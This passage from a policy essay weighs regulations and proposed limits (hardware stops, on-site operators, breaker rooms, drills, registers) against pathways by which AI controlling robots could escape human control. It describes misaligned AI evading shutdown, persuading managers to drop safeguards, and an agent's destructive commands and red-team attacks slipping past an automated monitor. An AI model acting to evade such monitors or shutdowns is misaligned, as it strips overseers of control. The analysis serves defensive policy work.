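International standards are voluntary, but makers use them to show that a machine is safe, and buyers often insist on them. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has one part for the robots and another for their installation in a workplace. According to a proposal published by BSI, Britain's standards body, ISO 10218 isn't enough for humanoids because it doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance to stay upright, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

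A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap by covering industrial robots that balance actively, on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which experts can still change a lot. According to Novanta, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around the middle of 2028. By then the Machinery Regulation will have applied for about a year and a half, so the first makers of humanoids will have to show that they comply with it without a standard written for their machines.

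Even the finished standard may not cover robots in every part of the AI production chain. The planned European version excludes hazards from working underground, in nuclear environments, or in corrosive or explosive surroundings, according to DIN, the German standards body. That would leave out humanoids in many mines, in nuclear plants and in some rooms where chip factories handle chemicals.

### American rules on work and power

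The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has long dealt with robots without a standard specific to them, relying on employers' general duty to protect workers from serious hazards and on rules for all machinery. One of these rules requires technicians to lock off a machine's power before repairing it.

OSHA's rules protect employees, so a server hall where robots had replaced all the workers could face fewer restrictions than one where people and robots worked together.

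A few older rules, written with blackouts and nuclear accidents in mind, do more to keep people involved. North American reliability standards require certified operators in the control rooms that run the grid, and federal rules require a licensed operator at the controls of a nuclear reactor. An AI therefore can't lawfully run either alone. These rules barely cover who repairs a transformer or a pump, so a utility could still replace its maintenance crews with robots and keep a few people in the control room.

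### Montana nearly required an off switch

A bill in the Montana Legislature (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to shut the AI down completely. Every year, they would also have had to test a plan for running the site without it.

The bill dealt with both tests of power. It would have kept people able to stop the AI, and its fallback plan would have limited how much they depended on it. A utility that had dismissed all its skilled workers would have struggled to pass a serious annual test, though the bill might have allowed a much easier one.

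Lawmakers then removed the shutdown requirement. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* quotes the deleted text, which required that the user be able to "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as passed, requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers recognised guidelines. The user has to write it "after deploying the system", but the act sets no deadline or penalty and requires no testing. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The act also exempts AI meant for a "narrow procedural task", which might include a program that only sends robots to replace failed disks.

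Most of the act protects computing from the government. State and local bodies may restrict lawful private use of computing resources only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act defines computing resources broadly enough to include a robot's sensors and software. A town that wanted to require a manual off switch at a data centre could therefore face a difficult court case. The legislature could still pass such a requirement itself, since it can amend the act.

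### Washington's ban on foreign robots

Federal action on humanoids has focused on where they are made. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves equipment that uses radio signals, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of security risks. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) bars new approvals for these robots unless the Department of War makes an exception. One of the government's reasons is that hostile actors might "remotely commandeer the robots".

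The ban covers humanoids, four-legged robots and other mobile robots that can navigate on land, according to CAICT's *United States* (2026), a summary by a Chinese government research institute. It could affect a wheeled repair robot made in Europe as well as a Chinese humanoid. The list blocks new approvals, so it doesn't by itself remove robots that American companies already use.

The US ban on foreign-made humanoid robots will probably affect where the robots are more than how many exist. Chinese robots made up about 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025, according to a Barclays estimate in ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), so the ban could slow the spread of humanoids in the United States until American factories catch up. A Morningstar analyst quoted in the same report expects little effect on China's overall progress, because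 China has a large manufacturing base at home and can export to other countries.

The flaws that researchers have found in Unitree's robots are good evidence for the security concern. But the ban doesn't require American robots to be more secure, and it doesn't address an American AI misusing robots that its own company gave it.

The same notice bans new models of foreign-made inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for use on the grid. The government fears that a foreign company could turn them off remotely. Remote off switches in general carry this risk. One that cuts a data centre's power is a safeguard if the right people control it, but an enemy could also use it, so security officials and people worried about loss of control may want opposite things.

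Congress has considered several similar measures:

- The Humanoid ROBOT Act, introduced in November 2025, would bar federal agencies and their contractors from using certain foreign humanoids, according to NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*.
- The American Security Robotics Act would stop the federal government from buying or operating ground robots made by foreign adversaries. Its sponsors announced it in Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries* (2026), and it went to a Senate committee.
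- The GUARD Act would put certain humanoids and four-legged robots on the FCC's list, as Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) explains. The FCC did much of this itself less than two months after the sponsors unveiled the bill.
- The House's version of the annual defence bill would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran, according to Richard Chen of the South China Morning Post.

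All four are about who made the robot. An American humanoid with no working stop button would be unaffected.

### China's standards

China makes most of the world's humanoids, so a Chinese rule on stopping them could reach more robots than a European or American one. In February 2026 a technical committee under the industry ministry released the country's first national standard system for humanoids and embodied AI (AI that acts through a body). More than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped develop it, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026).

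The system sorts standards into six parts, on subjects ranging from limbs and computing to safety and ethics. The committee says the safety and ethics standards will apply throughout a robot's life (CGTN, 2026). The detailed requirements belong in the individual standards, and it isn't clear whether any of these will require a human supervisor or a stop that the robot's AI can't override. Many Chinese national standards are also voluntary for companies.

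Five Shanghai industry groups published separate guidelines in 2024, which are also voluntary. The groups asked makers to ensure that humanoids don't threaten human security, and to set up warning and emergency response systems.

### Do AI companies treat control of robots as a danger sign?

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Between them, the 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. None sets a threshold for controlling robots or running the infrastructure an AI depends on.

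Infrastructure appears in these frameworks mainly as a target for hackers. A model might cross a threshold if it could break into a power station, but it wouldn't cross one just because the station's owner had put it in charge. The thresholds for AI research may help indirectly, because Cotra expects AI to automate its own research before physical work. Google DeepMind's framework also covers models that might reason well enough to undermine human control, which matters whether or not they have robots.

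A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That would cover a violent takeover of a power plant, but not a company's decision to stop training technicians.

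AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The reported commitments cover how companies oversee their AI in general, and none is specifically about robots, though an auditor might choose to examine how a model controls them. The six include Google and Meta, which both work on robots, but none of the largest humanoid makers.

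### Which rules would affect a loss of control?

The last column of this table refers to the five ways people could lose control of an AI that runs robots. "Slightly" means a rule might help even though it was written for another purpose.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 | Pathway it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | A working stop, a human supervisor for mobile robots, protection against hacking | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Shutdown stops working; hijacked robots |
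| EU rules for high-risk AI in machinery | Human oversight and other duties based on the AI Act | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Shutdown stops working |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Human oversight of AI safety components | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Shutdown stops working; shared fault |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers assess and reduce systemic risks | In force | Open build-up, if the assessment reveals misalignment |
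| ISO 10218 | Safe design and installation of industrial robots | Published, voluntary | Shutdown stops working, slightly |
| ISO 25785-1 | Safe design of industrial robots that balance | Committee draft | Shutdown stops working, slightly |
| OSHA rules | Employers protect workers from machines | In force | None |
| American grid and nuclear staffing rules | Qualified people in control rooms | Long-standing | Technicians disappear, slightly |
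| Montana's act | A risk policy, written after the AI is in use | In force since 2025 | Almost none |
| Montana's original bill | Full shutdown and a yearly test of running without AI | Lawmakers removed these duties | Shutdown stops working; technicians disappear |
| FCC robot ban | No new approvals for foreign-made mobile robots without an exception | In force since 28 July 2026 | Hijacked robots |
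| Bills on foreign robots | Mostly limits on federal purchase and use | Introduced; the House passed one in its defence bill | Hijacked robots |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk | Signed in September 2025 | Open build-up, slightly |
| China's standard system | Subjects for standards, including safety and ethics | Released in February 2026 | Unclear |
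| Company safety frameworks | Stronger protection when a model gains certain abilities | Mostly voluntary | Open build-up, slightly |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December 2026 | None specifically |

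## What further limits have been proposed, and would they work?

No law in force seems to limit how independent of people AI can become. Researchers and commentators have proposed several limits, and a few more follow from the ways people could lose control. The value of each depends on which of the five pathways it blocks, whether anyone could detect a breach, what it would cost, and whether it would survive competition between companies and between countries.

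### Keeping AI away from the controls

Lee gave the broadest advice in May 2023, in the Understanding AI essay that set out his doubts about an AI takeover. He argued that people should stay in charge of power plants, factories and other infrastructure, whatever goals AI turns out to have. This approach, which he called "physicalism", would include protecting infrastructure from hackers and being cautious about humanoids, self-driving cars and military drones. He cited a recommendation from Matthew Middelsteadt, a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center, that safety-critical systems run on separate networks and be controlled by workers on site. For self-driving cars, Lee suggested a manual override, or a cap on their number if nobody could make them secure.

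His reason is that limiting the damage a hostile AI can do looks easier than preventing every hostile AI from existing. Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because some AIs would faithfully serve criminals or enemy governments.

Following the advice would help with all five pathways, since an AI that controls no machines can't lock a door or misuse a robot. It wouldn't stop an AI that acted through people. If the AI only made recommendations to the person at the controls, that person might follow every one, and a breach would be hard to spot. Harmful software can also get onto a separate network. Iran's uranium enrichment plant had no internet connection, yet a computer worm damaged its centrifuges around 2010, probably after somebody carried the worm in on a USB stick.

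That worm is one of three attacks on physical facilities that Middelsteadt considered the most important of the previous 15 years. Lee found the short list reassuring. He wrote that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and ten times more damaging, they would be a nuisance, not a threat to humanity's existence. But "nuisance" seems too mild for 20 attacks a year, when one modelled on Ukraine's 2015 blackout would cut power to two million people. Ukraine recovered quickly because its crews could restore the power by hand, so Lee's optimism depends on keeping human workers, as he wants to do.

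Butler (2025), in *Embodied AI is the red line we cannot cross*, goes much further and calls for an international treaty that would bar AI from robot bodies, vehicles, aircraft, power grids, water systems and communications. Even the arms on a car assembly line would have to stay fully under human control. Robotaxis and some of the software that runs chip factories already break these rules, so governments would have to dismantle things people use every day. Butler's treaty is too sweeping to survive competition. Lee's advice is easier to accept but vaguer, because "be cautious" doesn't specify when a company should stop. He conceded in the comments that people might lack the discipline to follow it.

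### Two suggestions from Lee's readers

Two readers of Understanding AI proposed more specific rules. One suggested banning robots that can do physical work only people can do now, such as repairing power lines and replacing servers, so that "the computers still need us to maintain them". The other thought a milder rule would be enough, which would allow repair robots as long as an operator on the site controlled them, not someone on the internet. One operator could run up to ten robots.

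One reader replied that people can see whether a robot has human-level dexterity but can't easily see whether it has a wireless connection. This matters because a rule has to be enforceable worldwide against the minority who would gain by breaking it. The reader admitted that a dexterity ban would have a "huge economic cost" but thought the benefit might still be worth it.

Dexterity is easier to detect than a hidden radio only if it comes from the hardware. If Binder is right that a good controller can do a lot with a crude hand, a software update could make a clumsy robot dexterous without changing anything an inspector could see. A ban on humanlike hands alone would still allow Microsoft's transceiver robot, which uses a special-purpose gripper, but a ban on every gripper that might one day be good enough would outlaw most robot arms.

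That narrower ban could still have some value, because it would slow the loss of technicians and the open build-up of an automated industry. Specialised machines would take over the server halls, but people would probably keep the odd jobs in mines, substations and crawl spaces for longer. The ban would also be the hardest limit to keep in place, because a country that ignored it could automate its factories while others couldn't. The reader expected the law-abiding countries to defeat such a country with big, clunky robots, but that seems unlikely if it could build machines much faster than they could.

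The on-site rule has a different gap, because an AI running in the data centre is already on the site and could reach the robots through the building's own network without using the internet. The rule would have to ban commands from the servers as well. Regulators could at least find the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a data centre's power capacity by measuring its chillers and cooling towers in satellite images. Inspectors can use those images to decide where to go, but not to see who does the repairs inside.

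### Robots that a general AI can't command

Vermeer and colleagues offer the most detailed list of limits, as examples for policymakers to consider. They suggest prohibiting general AI in the software that controls mobile robots. The robots would instead run narrow AI built for navigation and particular tasks. A general AI could help create that software, but only with a person's permission and supervision. Only authorised human controllers could use the robots' radio links, with small exceptions. Robots would accept software updates only while plugged in at an authorised charging station.

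In a data centre, the general AI might be allowed to report a fault but not to direct the repair. A ticket could contain only a rack number and a fault code, and the robot's own software would decide what to do. This would make it much harder for an AI to have a robot block a door or reconnect a server, but an AI that reported false faults could still get the robots to unplug working machines.

Narrow software would help keep shutdown working and make hijacked robots less useful. It would do less to keep technicians employed, because a robot running narrow software can also replace a person.

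The rule would be difficult to enforce because "general" has no clear boundary. The robot model π0 contains a language model with 2 billion parameters, and lawyers could argue over whether that makes it general. Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving a robot only the computing power its job requires, which would be easier to check because an inspector can look up what a chip can do. A robot with a small computer and no connection to a bigger one can't run a large model, regardless of how the model is classified.

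How well narrow software could replace a general planner depends on the job. Narrow software can handle server connectors because they are standardized, but a general planner would be far more useful for repairs that come up only twice a year. Companies that used a general planner would need fewer people, so few would give it up voluntarily.

Requiring wired updates would cost less, but it would be less effective than it appears. Many robots recharge every few hours, so a bad update could spread through the charging stations to a whole fleet within a day. Operators would still have to test each update on a few robots first.

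### Keeping the switches and the keys

Vermeer and colleagues would also require robots to carry receivers for shutdown and keep-away signals, and beacons that broadcast their location and condition. A malfunctioning robot would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. These devices would help with a malfunctioning or lost robot. But as one reader of Lee's essay pointed out, a limit doesn't restrict an AI that can change it, and that includes limits that depend on software obeying a shutdown signal.

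A stop that doesn't depend on the AI therefore needs its own hardware. On a robot, this could be a separate receiver wired to the battery, with a short delay so that a humanoid can sit down before the power cuts out. For a whole site, it could be a breaker outside the fence.

People could also reserve a few tasks for themselves, chiefly cutting the power and controlling access to the building. Robots would never enter the room with the main breakers, and the doors would have mechanical locks as well as electronic ones. Nobody seems to have proposed this as a rule for repair robots. It is an inference from Facebook's 2021 outage, when several ways into the company's systems failed together, and it combines Lee's on-site workers with the robot keep-out zones that Vermeer and colleagues suggest for vulnerable sites.

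This is one of the cheapest limits. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would take about ten staff, and some sites could rely on the grid operator's crew. An auditor could test it by asking someone to cut the power to one hall and timing them. Competition would give owners little reason to drop it, because they already want a way to isolate a building in a fire.

Power cut-offs are less reliable when an AI runs at many sites. If it runs at 50 sites and each cut-off independently works 95% of the time, the chance that all 50 work is only about 8%. Cutting the power would still stop most of the AI's computing, but stopping all of it would take drills that involve many companies at once. Cut-offs also work only if someone is willing to use them.

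### More than one supplier, and people who can take over

Splitting a fleet among several suppliers would limit the damage from a single fault. This is another inference, drawn from the CrowdStrike outage, and not an established proposal for repair robots. If a supplier has a 5% chance each year of sending out an update that disables all its robots, a site that uses only that supplier has the same chance of losing its whole fleet. With three suppliers that each provide a third of the fleet and whose faults are independent, the chance of losing at least a third rises to 14%, but the chance of losing all of it in the same year falls to about one in 8,000.

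The calculation no longer holds if all three suppliers license the same AI model. An inspector would need to know which model each robot runs. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes records that would show this by linking each model version to the sites where it works. Using several suppliers would cost operators more in spares and training, though large operators often do so anyway to get better prices. Meta is already testing robots from three companies.

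Every supplier could fail, or people may want to switch off every robot, so sites also need technicians who can do the work themselves. Montana's original bill came closest to requiring this because it called for a yearly test of a plan for running without AI. A stronger version (again an inference) would have technicians do perhaps a tenth of all repairs by hand and stop using the robots for a few days each quarter. Designers would also have to leave aisles wide enough for people.

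This limit directly addresses the loss of technicians, and it would speed up recovery from a shared fault. An auditor can check it by watching people make repairs. A company could cheat by flying in experts for the day, so the audit would have to be unannounced.

Competition is a bigger problem for training technicians than for cut-offs, because a company that trains them pays every year, while a rival can hire them away or do without them and charge less. Liability could change that. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) recommends clearer rules on who pays when a robot causes harm, along with mandatory testing and certification. These recommendations aren't meant to keep AI dependent on people, but if an owner had to pay for damage done by an AI it couldn't switch off, its insurer would have a good reason to ask for drills.

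### Counting robots and counting people

With a register, governments would know where robots are and what they do. Liu wants large users to report regularly on each system and model version, the site, the tasks, the robots' operating hours and the effects on workers. Liu's aim is to protect workers and regions from sudden change, but the same information would help anyone watching for a loss of control.

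In Liu's example for warehouses, the trigger for an official review is a rise of more than 20% in robots' hours within a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. Liu says that nobody has validated these illustrative numbers. A company that lost exactly 10% of its technicians every year would never set off the trigger, but measuring the fall from a fixed starting year would solve this. Another of Liu's triggers, when one platform controls more than half of the automated work in a region, would catch some fleets that share a single point of failure.

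Liu asks for outside checks because companies might manipulate what they report. Small trials would have lighter duties than large fleets. Liu would also base the duties on where a robot works, so that a foreign maker couldn't escape them by staying abroad.

A cap on the number of robots would be far more contentious than a register. It could slow an open build-up of robot factories, but rival countries would have to trust each other to obey it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that limits on AI should be hard and unambiguous so that each side can verify them. He would cap computing power, which is much easier to control than the abilities of software.

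Robots are hard to count, as the conflicting figures for humanoid shipments show. A treaty might work better if it tracked a part that each humanoid needs many of, such as high-precision gear reducers. This is only an inference, and tracking would get harder as more factories made the part. A cap on the number of robots would also barely account for how much people depend on them, because 5,000 humanoids that can repair chip-making machines matter more than half a million that dance in shopping centres.

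Cotra has proposed tracking how many people AI still depends on. This wouldn't block any pathway by itself, but it could show when the other limits were becoming urgent, and it wouldn't require any company to slow down.

The final stage would be the hardest to see because, as Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence, nobody hands work over to AI that can barely do it. One way to detect it would be to let the robots run a single site for a week, with technicians standing by, and record every time the robots needed help. But a misaligned AI could learn from the same test how close it was to managing alone.

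Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* asks whether AI's reliance on people can be strengthened, and which regulatory or supply problems might delay the use of robots that are technically ready. It says almost no research connects robotics to questions like these, and offers to fund people to do it.

### How the limits compare

The ratings here are judgements based on the arguments above, since hardly anyone has tried these limits on repair robots.

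| Limit | Where it comes from | Pathway it would help block | Could anyone detect a breach? | Cost | Would it survive competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI away from infrastructure | Lee; Butler | All five, in part | Not if the AI only gives advice | High | Unlikely |
| On-site operators | A reader of Lee's essay | Shutdown stops working; hijacked robots | Staff are easy to count, hidden links aren't | Low in data centres, high elsewhere | Possibly, in data centres |
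| Ban on dexterous robots | A reader of Lee's essay | Technicians disappear; open build-up | Only if the hands give it away | Very high | Very unlikely |
| Narrow robot software | Vermeer and colleagues | Shutdown stops working; hijacked robots | Partly, by checking the chips | Moderate | Only with a legal requirement |
| Power and doors reserved for people | Inference | Shutdown stops working | Yes, with a drill | Low | Probably |
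| Independent stop on each robot | Partly Vermeer and colleagues | Shutdown stops working; hijacked robots | Yes, with a test | Low | Probably |
| Several suppliers and models | Inference | Shared fault | With good records | Moderate | Possibly |
| Register of robots | Liu, to protect workers | None directly | With outside checks | Low | Possibly |
| Cap on robots | Lee, for self-driving cars | Open build-up | With difficulty | Very high | Very unlikely |
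| Trained technicians and drills | Montana's original bill; inference | Technicians disappear; shared fault | Yes, if unannounced | Moderate | Only with a rule or pressure from insurers |
| Count of the people AI needs | Cotra | None directly | Not applicable | Low | Probably |

Limits are most likely to last if they help a company even when its rivals ignore them. For example, an owner that can cut the power to its own site is safer whatever anyone else does. By contrast, a cap or a dexterity ban achieves little unless nearly every country adopts it.

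### One operator for every ten robots

The on-site rule would cost about $7.5 million a year at a data centre with 100 repair robots working around the clock and one operator for every ten robots. Keeping ten operators on duty at all times takes 1,680 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that requires 42 people, or about 50 once holidays, illness and training are included. The estimate assumes each person costs $150,000 a year in pay and overheads.

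The value of the computing can be estimated from a site the size of Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of building a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which includes power for cooling and other overheads. A 300-megawatt site would therefore cost roughly $9 billion to $13 billion, or around $2 billion a year over five years, before electricity. The operators would add about 0.4% to that annual cost.

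The share could be even smaller when measured against rent. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and the newer Colossus II. The operators' $7.5 million is 0.05% of a year's rent, though two sites would need more robots and more people.

The share spent on operators rises at smaller sites. A 30-megawatt data centre that needed just as many robots would spend almost 4% of its yearly building cost on operators, though it would probably need far fewer robots and operators. Cost is therefore a weak objection to the rule for large AI data centres.

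It is much less certain that the operators would stop anything. Nobody can steer ten robots by hand at once, so the operator would mostly be approving what software proposed. The best evidence comes from computer programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people using the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

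Testers got worse with practice, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If each robot did one repair an hour and asked for approval six times per repair, an operator with ten robots would get one request a minute. The operator would pass 50 requests in the first hour and spend the rest of an eight-hour shift beyond the point where testers missed about 95% of the dangerous commands.

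An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The people caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices that is close to data-centre work. Claude tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and delete others, which would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The check flagged the commands before they ran.

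Handing the job to a second AI doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check, and after Anthropic strengthened it, it still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks. Apollo designed those attacks to get through, but a capable misaligned AI might design its own. A checker from the same developer could also share the first AI's flaws. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

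The experiment's results may not apply directly to robots. The testers were working on somebody else's practice project, while an operator might have a friend standing next to the rack and so be more careful. A robot heading for the wrong door is also easier to recognise than a bad line of code. But a technician on the night shift could see thousands of harmless requests before a harmful one, and might stop checking closely.

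Even an inattentive operator is some obstacle to a plan with many steps. Suppose an AI needs 20 separate harmful approvals and the operator has an independent 5% chance of catching each. The operator then has a 64% chance of catching at least one. For a single harmful act, such as cutting one important cable, the chance is only 5%. An AI that could make every step look routine would be caught less often than this.

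Operators could catch more dangerous requests by approving whole repairs instead of single steps. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests they read plans more carefully than single steps, although they may have rejected many for reasons unrelated to safety. Managers could also add fake dangerous requests to keep operators alert, as airport security does with fake weapons in X-ray images.

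The operators' presence may matter more than their approval. If the robots physically couldn't move without an operator's key in a switch, 50 people could stop all robotic repairs by going home. They would have that leverage even if they never read the requests they approved, but they would keep it only if they were hard to replace. Since anyone can learn to turn a key, the rule works best if the operators are also the technicians who can do the repairs.

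### What would people give up?

The strongest economic objection to these limits is that general-purpose robots are valuable for the same reason they are risky. Coefficient Giving notes that cheap, abundant physical labour could relieve poverty and make people's lives more comfortable. Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, restrictions on what robots can do that wouldn't hurt competitiveness.

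The operator rule would add proportionally more to the cost of robot labour as robots get cheaper. An operator who costs $150,000 a year costs about $72 an hour, or $7.20 for each of ten robots. If a humanoid costs $18 an hour to run, which is Forethought's rough estimate, the rule makes robot labour 40% more expensive. If that cost falls to $1 an hour, the rule makes robot labour about eight times as expensive. The added cost would matter little to a data centre, because its chips are worth so much, but it would matter to a farm or a warehouse, whose owner would soon lobby for one operator per 100 robots. Applying the rule only to the AI production chain would avoid most of that cost, though some mines and parts factories in the chain also have thin margins.

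Robots could also take over dangerous work, such as repairing high-voltage lines. This is a good argument against reserving whole jobs for people, but a weaker one against reserving control of a switch, since a person can open a breaker from a safe distance with a mechanical or wired control that the AI can't reach. Automation also doesn't always make work safer. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after companies brought in AI-controlled robots.

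Another concern is the shortage of workers. Companies that run data centres already struggle to hire, and Perlo and colleagues expect robots to fill important jobs in farming and manufacturing as working-age populations shrink. But staffing 1,000 large data centres with 50 operators each would take 50,000 people, about 2% of the 2.3 million that Uptime Institute projected the sector would need by 2025. It would be harder to find enough people with the right skills, especially if companies stopped training them.

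### What if rivals don't comply?

A company that keeps human technicians could lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that caps its robots could fall behind one that doesn't. The military has its own reasons to automate. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a ban needs broad agreement that it is necessary, that some makers would follow its wording while evading its purpose, and that inspectors might not keep up with the number of robots.

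These are good reasons to doubt caps and bans, especially while China makes most of the world's humanoids. They are much weaker reasons to doubt cut-offs, independent stops and drills. No government gains by being unable to switch off its own AI, and an enemy that hijacked a fleet would do the most damage in a country that had dismissed its repair crews. A rule covering every robot that works in a country would also bind foreign and domestic companies alike.

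Time pressure is more of a problem. In an urgent crisis or an arms race, a government might suspend drills and assign more robots to each operator. Limits built into hardware, such as a mechanical lock or a breaker outside the fence, would take longer to undo than a staffing rule. Vermeer and colleagues argue for acting early, while designs and standards are still easy to change.

### Would aligning AI be a better use of effort?

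One reader of Lee's essay thought his plan to keep AI out of the physical world was a more expensive way to deal with the risk than alignment. The reader argued that the plan would sacrifice a great deal of productivity, whereas a well-aligned AI could run the machines and leave everyone better off. The reader compared adopting the plan now to burning a bed in case there was a monster underneath, but thought it would make sense to consider it if alignment proved too hard.

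The comparison is fair for a ban on dexterous robots and for Butler's treaty, but less fair for a locked breaker room. The cheaper limits also wouldn't take much away from alignment research, because the electricians who would run the drills wouldn't otherwise be doing that research. Another reader thought that limits and alignment research complemented each other.

The order the reader suggests is also risky. Because nobody can yet confirm a model's goals, people might not find out that alignment had failed until the AI was already running the robots. By then the technicians could have retired, and a company would need years to train new ones. Alignment also wouldn't help much against someone who deliberately gave an AI harmful goals or hijacked robots that a well-aligned AI was running.

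The limits would achieve much less without progress on alignment. A misaligned AI that couldn't command any robots could still gradually persuade managers to cancel the drills and remove the locks by presenting each change as a sensible saving.
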